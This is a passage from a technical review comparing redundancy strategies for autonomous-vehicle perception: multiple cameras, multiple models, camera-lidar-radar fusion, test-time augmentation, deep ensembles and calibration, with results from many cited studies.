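| 4 | 0.886 | 0.394 | 0.950 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.374 | 0.956 | 0.559 |

Adding cameras or models raises coverage, but the combined output gets steadily worse with more cameras and mostly better with more models. Certainty falls to 0.687 with five cameras and 0.628 with five models. The experiment was much harder on the cameras than on the models, so these results favour models less decisively than they seem to.

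Scoring every camera against the centre camera's view puts the side cameras at a large disadvantage. When a camera moves sideways, an object facing it shifts in the image by a fraction of the object's width equal to the camera's displacement divided by the object's real width. A stop sign about 75 centimetres wide therefore shifts by 40% of its width when the camera moves 30 centimetres. The overlap between the sign's boxes in the two views is then only 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5.

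An accurate box from a side camera counts as both a missed sign and a false alarm unless the software corrects for the camera's position. Nagao and Machida describe no such correction, and they attribute the side cameras' low scores to objects that appear displaced or hidden. Alone, the two cameras nearest the centre scored 0.394 and 0.385, and the two outer ones scored 0.206 and 0.243. The displacement would also stop the voting rule from grouping boxes for the same object.

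By contrast, most of the added models were stronger than the first. YOLOv8n scored 0.522 alone, and the next three detectors scored 0.530, 0.588 and 0.570. The fifth, SSD, scored only 0.427, and adding it lowered the combined score.

Nagao and Machida's results for all pairs of detectors allow a fairer comparison. YOLOv8n and SSD together have a coverage of 0.847, almost the same as the 0.845 for YOLOv8n on two cameras. Under the affirmative rule, the two models have a combined mAP of 0.487 and the two cameras have 0.436, both below YOLOv8n's own score. Most of the difference between adding a model and adding a camera disappears when the second model is nearly as weak as the second view.

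Coverage can also rise when the system finds nothing new. For each image, Nagao and Machida list every real object and every false alarm from any output, then find the share of the list that all outputs get wrong. Coverage is one minus the average of that share across images. Suppose an image contains four objects and a detector finds three of them, for a coverage of 0.75. A second detector finds the same three and also reports a sign that is not there. The list now has five entries and both detectors are wrong only about the missed object, so coverage rises to 0.80. Displaced boxes from the side cameras could raise coverage in the same way.

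Nagao and Machida also report a stricter measure, the share of images for which at least one output contains no mistakes. It rises from 0.689 to 0.742 with five cameras and to 0.771 with five models. With two cameras it is 0.713, slightly higher than the 0.710 with two models.

The best combined score, 0.609 with four models, was only 0.021 higher than the 0.588 that RetinaNet, one of the four, scored alone. The voting rule may also have helped the four-model score. Nagao and Machida's version of consensus keeps a detection if at least half of the outputs contain it, so two votes are enough with three or four detectors, but five detectors need three.

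They then tested all 21 pairs and all 35 trios from a pool of seven detectors. Only four of these 56 combinations scored higher than RetinaNet alone under any of the three voting rules. All four included RetinaNet, and the best scored 0.593.

Across the 35 trios, coverage correlated with mAP at 0.72 under the affirmative rule, 0.61 under consensus and 0.41 under the unanimous rule. Coverage is therefore a useful first filter, but high coverage does not guarantee high mAP. The pair with the highest coverage, FCOS and SSD at 0.929, had an mAP of 0.551 under the affirmative rule, lower than the 0.570 for FCOS alone.

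Nagao and Machida advise designers adding a third detector to choose one that has low certainty when paired with each of the first two, because it probably behaves differently from both. This advice could lead designers to choose an inaccurate detector, because inaccuracy also lowers certainty. The two pairs with the lowest certainty both contain SSD, the weakest of the five detectors whose individual scores they report.

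### From detections to collisions

A higher mAP does not necessarily make a car safer. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) measured collisions while one, two or three detectors guided a car along a short single-lane route in the CARLA simulator. They used three sizes of YOLOv5 and made faulty versions by randomly changing weights in one layer, to imitate memory errors or an attack on the software. Every detector received the same input.

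The system used two or three detectors and accepted an output only if at least two agreed on the label and the position of the box. Otherwise it gave no output, and the car did not update its speed or acceleration.

Each healthy detector drove ten runs alone without a collision, while each faulty one collided in nine runs out of ten. A healthy detector paired with a faulty one collided in six or seven runs, depending on the pair. Such a pair has at least the coverage of its healthy member, so the system had a usable answer, but it discarded that answer because the other detector's output conflicted with it.

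The car began each run close behind another vehicle. With the detector pairs, it first collided at about frame 65 on average. With a single faulty detector, it first collided somewhat later, between frames 89 and 119, so a missing output can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

Three detectors performed much better. With two healthy members and one faulty one, the car completed all 20 runs without a collision. With one healthy member and two faulty ones, it collided in five or seven of ten runs, but the first collision came much later on average, at frame 272 or 335. Wen and colleagues point out that the delay could give a car time to take evasive action.

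Twenty runs on one short route is a small sample, compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. There were no collisions with healthy detectors, so the experiment also can't show whether voting prevents accidents caused by ordinary perception errors. It does identify one fault, damaged network weights, for which transformed copies would be a poor substitute for extra models, because with only one network every copy of the image passes through the same damaged weights.

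## Does a second sensor add more than a transformed copy?

Transformed copies of an image share a network, and they also lack any information the original failed to capture. If glare has washed out a stop sign, the sign is missing from every copy. A second sensor may have recorded the sign, depending on why the first one missed it.

### What the image lacks

Let Y be the true label, X the camera image and Z the reading of a second sensor. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For any transformation T,

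I(Y; X, T(X)) = I(Y; X),

because anyone who has X can compute T(X). Adding random noise doesn't change this, since the noise contains no information about the sign. For a second sensor,

I(Y; X, Z) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; Z | X),

where the last term is the information about the label that Z adds to X.

Transformed copies can still help, because networks do not use all the information in an image. Suppose a model misreads 10% of stop signs, 4% because glare has hidden the sign and 6% because the network mishandles a readable image. Apart from lucky guesses, copies can correct at most the 6%. Adding any number of models that receive the same image has the same limit, but a second sensor can also correct some of the glare errors.

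A second camera measures the same kind of light from another position, which helps against glare but not against darkness. Lidar instead emits infrared laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from their reflections. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, reports that lidar measures depth precisely, while cameras provide fine detail but perform poorly in low light. Radar works well in fog and rain but has a lower resolution. At night, lidar might confirm that a post holds an eight-sided plate, but it would capture little of the plate's colour or lettering.

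In late fusion, each sensor has its own network and the system merges the networks' detections, as in an N-version system. In early fusion, the system merges the sensor data first, for example by attaching image features to lidar points, and a single network processes the result. Many recent detectors merge the sensors' features partway through the network. These detectors and early-fusion systems produce only one set of detections, so there are no separate outputs to compare.

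### Five views of a digit

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, measured how much different views reduce error correlation. They used 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits represented as three-dimensional point clouds. They projected each digit onto a plane from five fixed angles and trained a separate small network for each angle, whereas Nagao and Machida used one detector for all five cameras. In another experiment, they trained five networks on identical images of handwritten letters.

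| | Letters, same image | Digits, five views |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy of each network | 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| At least one right (coverage) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| At least three right | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| All five right (certainty) | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy of averaged output | 0.92 | 0.89 |

An error correlation of 0 means that two networks fail independently, and 1 means that they always fail together. If both networks have error rate p and their error correlation is ρ, the overlap α in Machida's model is p + ρ(1 − p), which gives about 0.70 for the letters and 0.43 for the five views. Averaging the five views raised the score seven percentage points above that of the best single view, while averaging the letter networks added only about one point.

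The digit networks were much weaker than the letter networks, so they had more room to improve. Each view also had its own network, so the experiment combined input diversity with model diversity. Separating their effects would require five networks trained on a single view of the same digits.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train networks to make independent errors. They added a penalty to the usual training objective. When one network gave a wrong label, the penalty increased with the probability that another network assigned to that label. For two networks on the letters, a moderate penalty lowered the correlation from about 0.7 to 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the combined output by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A network can avoid another's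 mistakes by making different ones, which lowers the correlation without making the network more accurate.

The penalty did not help with the five views. Under the strongest penalty, the correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.15, but coverage also fell, from 0.97 to 0.88.

### How much testing redundancy could save

Low correlation matters most when failures must be extremely rare. Germany had about one road death per 250 million kilometres driven in 2019. In the most favourable scenario that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, an automated car has to be ten times safer, and perception may cause half of the remaining deaths. The tolerable rate is then p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre. A test of N kilometres without a death establishes this with 95% confidence if (1 − p)^N is at most 0.05, so N must be about 3/p, or 15 billion kilometres. At one labelled image every ten metres, that is 1.5 trillion images,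 and labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

Suppose instead that the car has two perception subsystems and fails only if both fail. If their failures are independent, each can fail at a rate of up to √p, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per kilometre. Testing both then takes 52 million images, a 28,712-fold reduction.

If each subsystem fails at rate q and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail together at a rate of about ρq + q². When q is tiny, the first term dominates, so even a correlation of 0.01 limits the saving to about 100-fold, or about 40-fold if each subsystem needs its own test set. A correlation of 0.24, as in the five-view experiment, would limit it to about fourfold even with a shared test set. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that the lowest correlation they measured would allow at most a tenfold saving.

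Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their toy experiments do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, but the formula does. Different sensors would need an extremely low error correlation to make such a safety test practical, and proving that the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as the original test.

### Colour and infrared detectors

Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, trained one vehicle detector on colour aerial images and another on infrared images. They tested both on a mix of 250 colour and 250 infrared images, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found).

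The infrared detector alone scored 0.680, while a vote between the infrared and colour detectors scored 0.672. The vote raised recall from 0.558 to 0.588 but lowered precision from 0.871 to 0.785. When both detectors found an object, they almost always gave it the same type, with a measured inconsistency rate of 0.0002. They also tended to miss the same objects. The infrared detector missed 44.2% of objects and the vote missed 41.2%, so the colour detector evidently missed about 93% of the objects that the infrared detector missed.

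This is weak evidence against using a second sensor, because each test scene came in either colour or infrared, not both. The experiment therefore tested both models on the same image of each scene, though one of them had trained only on the other kind of image.

Leiva and colleagues proposed abductive fusion as an alternative to voting. Their method first learns from each detector's training data which detections are likely to be wrong. It then chooses which detectors to trust for each class, labelling as many objects as possible while keeping contradictory labels below a set limit. It also scored 0.672, with almost no contradictions to resolve.

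Abductive fusion scored higher than the vote in a simulated attack that replaced one detector's label with a random wrong one. When the attack affected 90% of objects, the vote scored 0.376 and two versions of abductive fusion scored 0.395 and 0.410. Leiva and colleagues also tested six detectors, each trained for different weather, and made three of them output the same wrong label. At the same attack rate, the better version of abductive fusion averaged 0.42 and the vote averaged 0.35. Without an attack, the two scored almost the same.

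These attacks changed the labels rather than the images. The features the network extracted from the object presumably still matched its true class, which would make the false label easier to detect. An attacker who altered the object itself would probably change the features too.

### Bad weather and broken sensors

Tests of camera-lidar fusion are more informative because both sensors record every scene. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six fusion detectors on recorded driving data with 16 kinds of simulated corruption. On average, the detectors kept between 55% and 67% of their normal scores. The detector with the best normal score kept 62%.

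Losing several camera views and receiving incomplete lidar echoes each had little effect alone, but together they lowered the scores substantially. This is consistent with each sensor compensating for the other. However, removing some of the lidar's beams significantly lowered the scores even when the cameras worked normally.

A fusion network can come to depend on both of its inputs. If it needs lidar to locate an object and a camera to identify it, losing either one can cause the system to fail. Two sensors that each fail independently 10% of the time would then produce a system that fails 19% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if either sensor were enough on its own.

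Better design can reduce fusion detectors' dependence on lidar. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) reported that the fusion methods of the time could fail when the lidar malfunctioned. *MambaFusion* (2026) described a detector that kept 99.2% to 100% of its normal performance in tests with missing or disturbed lidar data. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) substantially improved an existing fusion detector's results by adding a module for missing or corrupted sensor data.

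Severe weather is a harder problem because it can affect both sensors at once. In Liu and colleagues' tests, simulated fog had little effect on detection until visibility fell to 50 metres, when scores dropped sharply. Snow reduced the mAP of four systems that map road markings and boundaries from 0.63–0.74 to 0.19–0.24. *MambaFusion* reports that its detector did worse than a rival in snow and attributes this to the deterioration of both sensors.

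Simulated bad weather did less damage to the detector in *DepthFusion* (2025), which lost less than 0.03 mAP, compared with an average loss of 0.067 across all corruptions. The damage probably depends heavily on the task and on how severe the simulated weather is.

### Attacks on several sensors

Some attacks can affect only one kind of sensor. Stickers on a stop sign change its appearance to a camera but barely change the lidar points (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*). *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that camera-lidar fusion usually resists attacks on one sensor better than a single-sensor network does. But fusion can still fail badly when only one sensor is attacked. The attacks in *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) altered only the camera's input, yet they reduced the mean average precision of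 camera-lidar detectors from 0.824 to 0.353.

Cao and colleagues designed objects whose shape misled both the camera and lidar networks. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining the two outputs could have recovered the object. The attacks succeeded in at least 91% of recorded driving scenes with the object added digitally, and in 85% to 90% of miniature tests with real sensors. In a driving simulator, the car hit the altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

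Random changes of about the same size to the cone's shape hid it from both networks in only 8% of scenes. The two networks therefore rarely fail together on a randomly distorted cone, but an attacker can search for a shape that makes both fail. Cao and colleagues also tried four input transformations as defences. Against the best, which smoothed the sensor data, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time.

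Adding radar can stop an attack designed for only two sensors. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, tested an earlier attack on cameras and lidar in 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar. The camera network detected only 1% of the target cars and the lidar network 51%, but radar detected all of them, so the attack never hid a car from the whole system.

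Zhu and colleagues then attacked all three sensors on a real test car. Recall fell from 0.97 to 0.04 for lidar, from 0.99 to 0.07 for the camera and from 1.00 to 0 for radar. All three missed the target together in 90% of frames, close to the 89% expected if their misses were independent. Independent failures give little protection when an attacker can make every sensor very likely to fail.

An attacker can also make the same false object appear in data from several sensors. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false camera and lidar data into 400 recorded scenes, and the perception system accepted the false object in 85.5% of them. They altered the data in software, so this figure does not measure how often a physical attack would work. Most studies in Khan and colleagues' review attacked a single sensor, so there is less evidence about attacks on sensor fusion.

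### When separate sensors fail separately

Littlewood and Miller's covariance term also applies to sensors. Two sensors tend to fail separately when the conditions that are hard for one are not hard for the other. Darkness impairs a camera but has much less effect on lidar, which supplies its own light. Stickers and broken lenses also mainly affect the camera. But a truck parked in front of a stop sign can hide it from every sensor on the car, and heavy snow can impair both cameras and lidar.

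Tests in clear weather can hide this shared weakness. Suppose it snows during 10% of driving, and a camera and a lidar each miss 50% of objects in snow and 2% otherwise, independently within each kind of weather. Both sensors would miss the same object only 0.04% of the time in a clear-weather test, but 2.5% of the time over all driving.

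## How do transformed copies and several models compare under distribution shift?

Machida's test images came from the same collections as the training images, so those experiments compared copies and models under familiar conditions. A car also has to recognize signs in conditions missing from its training data, such as heavy snow. It then needs sensible probabilities as well as correct labels, because a network that assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer can outweigh several that are right.

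### How each method makes a prediction

Test-time augmentation runs one network on several copies of an image, often made with random crops and flips. A deep ensemble runs several separately trained networks on the same image. Both usually average the resulting probabilities. Ten copies and ten networks take the same number of passes, but the ten networks need ten training runs and ten sets of stored weights rather than one of each.

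Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors on the training data. Many sets of weights achieve about equally low error, and the random starting weights affect which set training reaches. The resulting networks give the same answers on most familiar images but can give different answers on unfamiliar ones.

Networks' predictions differ more when their designs vary. Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, trained five designs 20 times each on CIFAR-10 and found that networks of the same design made similar predictions. They also compared two ensembles of 30 networks, a deep ensemble in which all the networks shared one design and an ensemble with varied designs. The average rate at which two networks disagreed was 76.7% of their average error rate in the deep ensemble and 94.6% in the varied one.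 It would be 200% if no two networks erred on the same image, because every error would then cause a disagreement. In Machida's terms, the average overlap α was at least 0.62 in the deep ensemble and at least 0.53 in the varied one.

Some systems use the geometric mean, which multiplies the N probabilities for a label and takes the N-th root, so one very low probability can outweigh several high ones. Suppose three outputs give "stop" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and give the rest to "speed limit 45". "Stop" wins under the ordinary mean, 0.60 to 0.40, but loses under the geometric mean, 0.20 to 0.21.

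### Scoring probabilities

A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the signs to which it assigns a "stop" probability of 0.8 should be stop signs. Calibration alone does not make a network useful. If half of all signs are stop signs, a network that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but does not help the car distinguish stop signs from other signs.

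Log-likelihood also rewards informative probabilities. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true label, averaged over all test images. Researchers often reverse the sign, so that lower is better. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.01 for the true label then score 0.11, 0.92 and 4.61, respectively.

Zaidi and colleagues prove that averaging probabilities never gives a higher log loss than the members' average log loss. For example, if two outputs give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their average log loss is 0.51, but their mean probability, 0.65, has a log loss of 0.43. The proof also applies to transformed copies of an image, but it does not guarantee that averaging over the copies will beat using the original image alone. Tight crops can be so much harder to classify than the original that averaging makes up only part of the difference.

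Developers can often improve the probabilities with temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a number T before this conversion. With two labels whose raw scores are 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. The order of the labels stays the same. Developers choose the T that gives the best log-likelihood on labelled images they have set aside.

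### Copies and networks at equal cost

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods at equal numbers of passes. The table gives their scores (lower is better) for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. All scores are after temperature scaling. A single network given the unaltered image scored 0.938.

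| Passes | Copies through one network | Separate networks, same image | Separate networks, each with its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 0.805 | 0.788 | 0.739 |

Separate networks beat copies in every row. Fifty copies through one network exactly matched the score of ten networks but took five times as many passes. Ten copies scored below five networks and probably matched two or three, judging by how quickly the ensemble's score levels off. Ashukha and colleagues describe one network with copies as performing close to a deep ensemble of the same size, which is fair at 50 passes but not at five.

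Transformed copies still did better than several more elaborate ways of building an ensemble with little computation. One such method saves a network's weights at intervals during a long training run and treats each saved version as a member. Fifty saved versions, all given the same image, performed only as well as 4.2 separately trained networks.

Transformed copies helped less on the much smaller CIFAR images. With a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, 100 copies reduced the error rate from 21.4% to 20.2%, while five separate networks reduced it to 17.5%. The transformations were mirror flips and shifts of up to four pixels, which allow only 162 different copies of an image, many of them nearly identical.

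Temperature scaling changed the ranking of the methods. Without it, giving each ImageNet network its own transformed copy of the image made the ensemble's log-likelihood worse, even though accuracy improved. After temperature scaling, the ensembles of ten and 50 networks did better with the copies than without them. Ashukha and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to the severe random crops. Milder crops avoided the problem, but severe ones could give better results once the temperature was corrected.

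None of these tests involved distribution shift. They used the same kinds of transformations as training, and T was fitted to images like those in the test. A car driving in snow for the first time would have no labelled snowy images for choosing T.

### As corruption increases

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested deep ensembles and other methods on images with increasing levels of corruption, such as noise and blur. Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased. Deep ensembles held up best on most measures, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images worked well on clean images but much less well on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling helped Ashukha and colleagues' augmented ensembles, but it might therefore fail when conditions change.

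Ovadia and colleagues' results support using several models under distribution shift, although their ensembles used several times the computation of the single network. They did not test transformed copies, so their results do not show whether copies could work as well.

Varying the networks' designs seems to help further. Zaidi and colleagues searched automatically for designs that work well together, and the resulting ensembles beat deep ensembles on accuracy, calibration and robustness to shift. On a reduced version of ImageNet without added corruption, one such ensemble beat a deep ensemble built from the best of 15,625 designs, although its members were weaker on average. One would expect this from Littlewood and Miller's covariance term if different images are hard for different designs. The search requires developers to train a pool of candidates before choosing the members, which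 adds to the total training.

### When copies turn right answers into wrong ones

A plain average gives every copy the same weight, including copies that no longer show the object. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020), Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues averaged a model's predictions over 30 copies of each image, made by combining flips, crops and slight zooms. Accuracy rose in nearly every test, but with a small network on ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed were wrong.

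Many of these errors came from crops. A crop can make a small or off-centre object dominate the image, which is why the averaged answer for a palace became "dome". In photographs of bougainvillea, some crops removed the white stamens that distinguish the flower. A tight crop of a stop sign could cut off its edges and leave a red patch.

Shanmugam and colleagues learned a weight for each transformation, or for each combination of transformation and label. On flower photographs, the learned weights raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small network, from 90.3% to 92.6%, while a plain average reached 90.5%. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the learned weights reached 76.8%, no better than the plain average at 76.9%, while the original image alone gave 75.8%.

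The learned weights helped more with a broader set of 128 transformations, which included changes of colour and contrast. A plain average raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.5% to 75.9%, and learned weights raised it to 76.4%. Only 37 of the 128 transformations had a weight above zero, so a system could skip the rest. These experiments did not test distribution shift or a deep ensemble, and they compared many passes with one. The method also assumes that its labelled images are representative of those in use, which is not true under distribution shift.

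Another approach uses the copies to repair the image. In *Dynamic Test-Time Augmentation via Differentiable Functions* (Enomoto, Busto and Eda, 2022), a helper network sets the strength and weight of each transformation for each image. The method blends the transformed copies into one image and passes only that image to the original classifier, whose weights stay fixed. This improved ResNet-50's robustness on ImageNet by 5.30 percentage points while maintaining its accuracy on clean images. The extra computation comes from the helper network and the transformations, since the classifier still runs only once.

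How well such a repair works can depend on which corruptions the helper network was trained on. Enomoto and colleagues point out that earlier studies trained on 15 kinds of corruption and tested on four others from the same broad categories: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Because developers often do not know what corruption to expect, the researchers added a "blind" test with no assumptions about it. They report that the method remained practical in that test.

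### Adapting the network to each image

Transformed copies can also supply a signal for changing the network itself. In Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, the software runs the network on several copies of a test image, averages the probabilities and computes their entropy,

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

where p(y) is the average probability of label y. Entropy is low when one label has nearly all the probability. The software then changes all of the network's weights by one small step in the direction that lowers H, and uses the adjusted network to classify the original image. The next image starts again from the original weights.

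H is low only when the network's predictions on the copies are confident and mostly agree. If the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.99 on one copy and 0.01 on another, it is confident on both, but the average is 0.5 and the entropy is high. The step therefore pushes the network towards the same confident answer on every copy. It uses no labels, so if the network gives the same wrong answer on most copies, the step will probably make it more confident in that answer.

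Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and RVT, a vision transformer designed for robustness, on three shifted versions of ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds artificial corruption, ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and ImageNet-A contains unusually difficult photographs. The first column is an error score scaled against an older network, and the other two are error rates in percent. Lower is better in all three columns.

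| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 |
| with averaged copies | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 |
| with adjusted normalisation | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 |
| with MEMO | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 |
| RVT | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| with averaged copies | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| with adjusted normalisation | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| with MEMO | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |

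Averaging predictions over transformed copies made both networks worse on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, probably in part because the transformations degraded images that were already hard to read. MEMO avoids part of this problem by taking its final answer from the original image. The transformations were chosen not to resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions, so this was a fair test of unfamiliar conditions. Averaging did help on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and on ImageNet-A it helped both networks more than MEMO did.

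Much of MEMO's gain for ResNet-50 on corrupted images came from a simpler adjustment that it includes by default. Some of the network's layers rescale their internal signals using averages recorded during training, and the adjustment mixes in the test image's own statistics with a weight of 1/17. This alone lowered the error score from 76.7 to 71.4, and the rest of MEMO lowered it to 69.9. For the transformer, the rest of MEMO contributed most of the gain.

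With ResNet-50, methods that adapt to many test images at once did better still on ImageNet-C. One of them, Tent, lowered the score to 54.4. These methods can estimate how the current corruption generally affects images, which might suit a car that records thousands of snowy images in a row. But they barely helped ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. With the transformer, they did worse than MEMO on ImageNet-C and worse than no adaptation on ImageNet-A. When Zhang and colleagues tried continual adaptation with MEMO, letting its changes accumulate from image to image, the network tended towards giving every image the same label.

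With 64 copies, MEMO and plain averaging took similar amounts of time, at 0.97 and 0.77 seconds per image. Both took far longer than one ordinary pass. Zhang and colleagues did not include a deep ensemble, so we cannot tell from their results whether 64 copies and an adaptation step are a better use of computation than a few extra networks.

### Returning a set of labels

A system that is unsure between labels can return several of them. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing this set of labels so that it contains the true one with a stated probability, say 95%. Developers take a collection of labelled images and, for each image, add up the network's probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. They then set a threshold that 95% of these totals don't exceed. For a new image, the system lists labels from the most likely down until their probabilities add up to the threshold.

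Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, replaced a network's ordinary probabilities with a weighted average of its probabilities over transformed copies of each image. On unshifted ImageNet photographs, this shrank the average prediction set from 37.8 labels to 31.2 when the sets were guaranteed to contain the true label at least 99% of the time, and from 5.6 to 4.9 when the guarantee was 95%. On images with four kinds of corruption, the sets were 14% smaller on average and contained the true label no less often than without the averaging. The guarantee does not hold under shift, because it depends on new images resembling the labelled images used for calibration.

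The gain came mostly from labels far down the list. A transformed copy might move the true label from 200th place to 100th, which lets the system leave out many of the wrong labels above it. The top label was corrected in only 3% of the sets that shrank, so a car that acts on one label would not benefit from most of the improvement.

This test compared up to 12 transformations with a single pass and did not include a deep ensemble. The transformations included blur and contrast changes, which resemble some common image corruptions, but the learned weights consistently excluded blur.

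### One larger network

Developers could also spend the extra computation on one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that this gives the same robustness as an ensemble. They found that an ensemble's performance on shifted images is largely predictable from its performance on ordinary ones, as a single network's is. A larger network that matched the ensemble on ordinary images was about as robust under shift and about as good at detecting unfamiliar images. On this view, ensembles do better on shifted images because they are better in general, and the variety among their members adds no special protection.

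Results from separate ImageNet tests suggest that the larger network can also need less computation than an ensemble or transformed copies. In Ashukha and colleagues' tests, one ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of photographs correctly. Running ten transformed copies of each photograph through it raised this to 78.4%, and using five separate ResNet-50s raised it to 78.8%. ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, scored 78.3% alone in Shanmugam and colleagues' tests. It needs roughly three times the arithmetic of ResNet-50, compared with five times for the ensemble and ten times for the copies. The training procedures may have differed and the photographs were not shifted, so this is only a rough comparison.

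The objection applies to copies as much as to ensembles. In their 2020 tests, Shanmugam and colleagues found that the benefit of averaging copies shrank as networks got larger. Copies still have the practical advantage that developers can add them to a network they cannot retrain. Wen and colleagues' driving simulations suggest that ensembles have a different advantage over a single larger network, because two undamaged networks can outvote a third with damaged weights.

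### Plankton in a Swiss lake

In a field study, *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) tried both methods on the same shifted images. They trained networks to sort underwater photographs from Lake Greifensee into 35 classes. They then labelled up to 1,000 new images from each of ten other days. The camera, its position and its depth had not changed, yet one small network's accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. Changes in how common each class was could not explain most of the drop, so the images within each class must have changed too.

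For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues used the vision transformer BEiT. They averaged its predictions over four rotated copies of each image, combined three separately trained BEiT networks, or did both. They trained the networks either with ordinary augmentation alone or with added changes of colour, blur, size and shape, which they chose after studying the shifted images. The table shows accuracy on the ten days combined.

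| Method | Ordinary training | Targeted training |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 78.2% | 79.3% |
| One network, four rotated copies | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| Three networks | 82.1% | 81.8% |
| Three networks, four rotated copies each | 82.4% | 82.9% |

With ordinary training, three networks gained 3.9 percentage points and four copies gained 1.3, even though the copies needed one more pass. The conditions otherwise favored the copies. Changes in orientation were among those associated with worse performance, so rotation addressed part of the actual shift. Rotation also suits plankton photographs because, unlike traffic signs, they have no right way up.

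The accuracies are probably a little optimistic, because Chen and colleagues used the same ten days to choose their methods. This is unlikely to explain the ensemble's lead, since they also used those days to choose rotation over flips and settle on four angles. But the lead depended heavily on how they trained the networks. With targeted training, the lead of three networks over four rotated copies fell from 2.6 percentage points to 0.6.

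## Can more varied training data do the work of several models?

Targeted augmentation narrowed the ensemble's lead in the plankton study, so varied training data may provide some of an ensemble's benefit. The finished system still runs only one network, once per image. But Chen and colleagues could study the shifted images first, whereas a car's developers usually have to prepare a network for conditions they can't examine in advance.

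### Mixing chains of alterations

Networks tend to memorise the particular alterations they train on. A network trained on one kind of blur may fail on another. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this by randomising almost every step of the augmentation.

For each training image x, the software builds a chain of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. It picks the operations and their strengths at random. It makes three such chains, c₁, c₂ and c₃, and blends their results with the original:

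x′ = m·x + (1 − m)[w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x)],

where m and the w's are random weights and the w's add up to 1. Several operations in a row can make a sign unrecognisable, but blending the chains with each other and with the original usually keeps the sign visible.

AugMix also penalises inconsistent predictions. The software makes two mixed versions of each image and runs the network on both and on the original, which gives three sets of probabilities, p₁, p₂ and p₃, with mean M. It then adds a multiple of the Jensen-Shannon divergence to the usual training objective:

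JS = H(M) − [H(p₁) + H(p₂) + H(p₃)]/3,

where H is the entropy that MEMO also uses. If the three "stop" probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.19. If all three are the same, it is zero, even if they are all 0.5. Unlike MEMO, AugMix also has the true label, so the penalty only has to reward agreement.

AugMix should therefore make test-time augmentation less useful, at least with similar alterations, because the network has already learned to ignore them.

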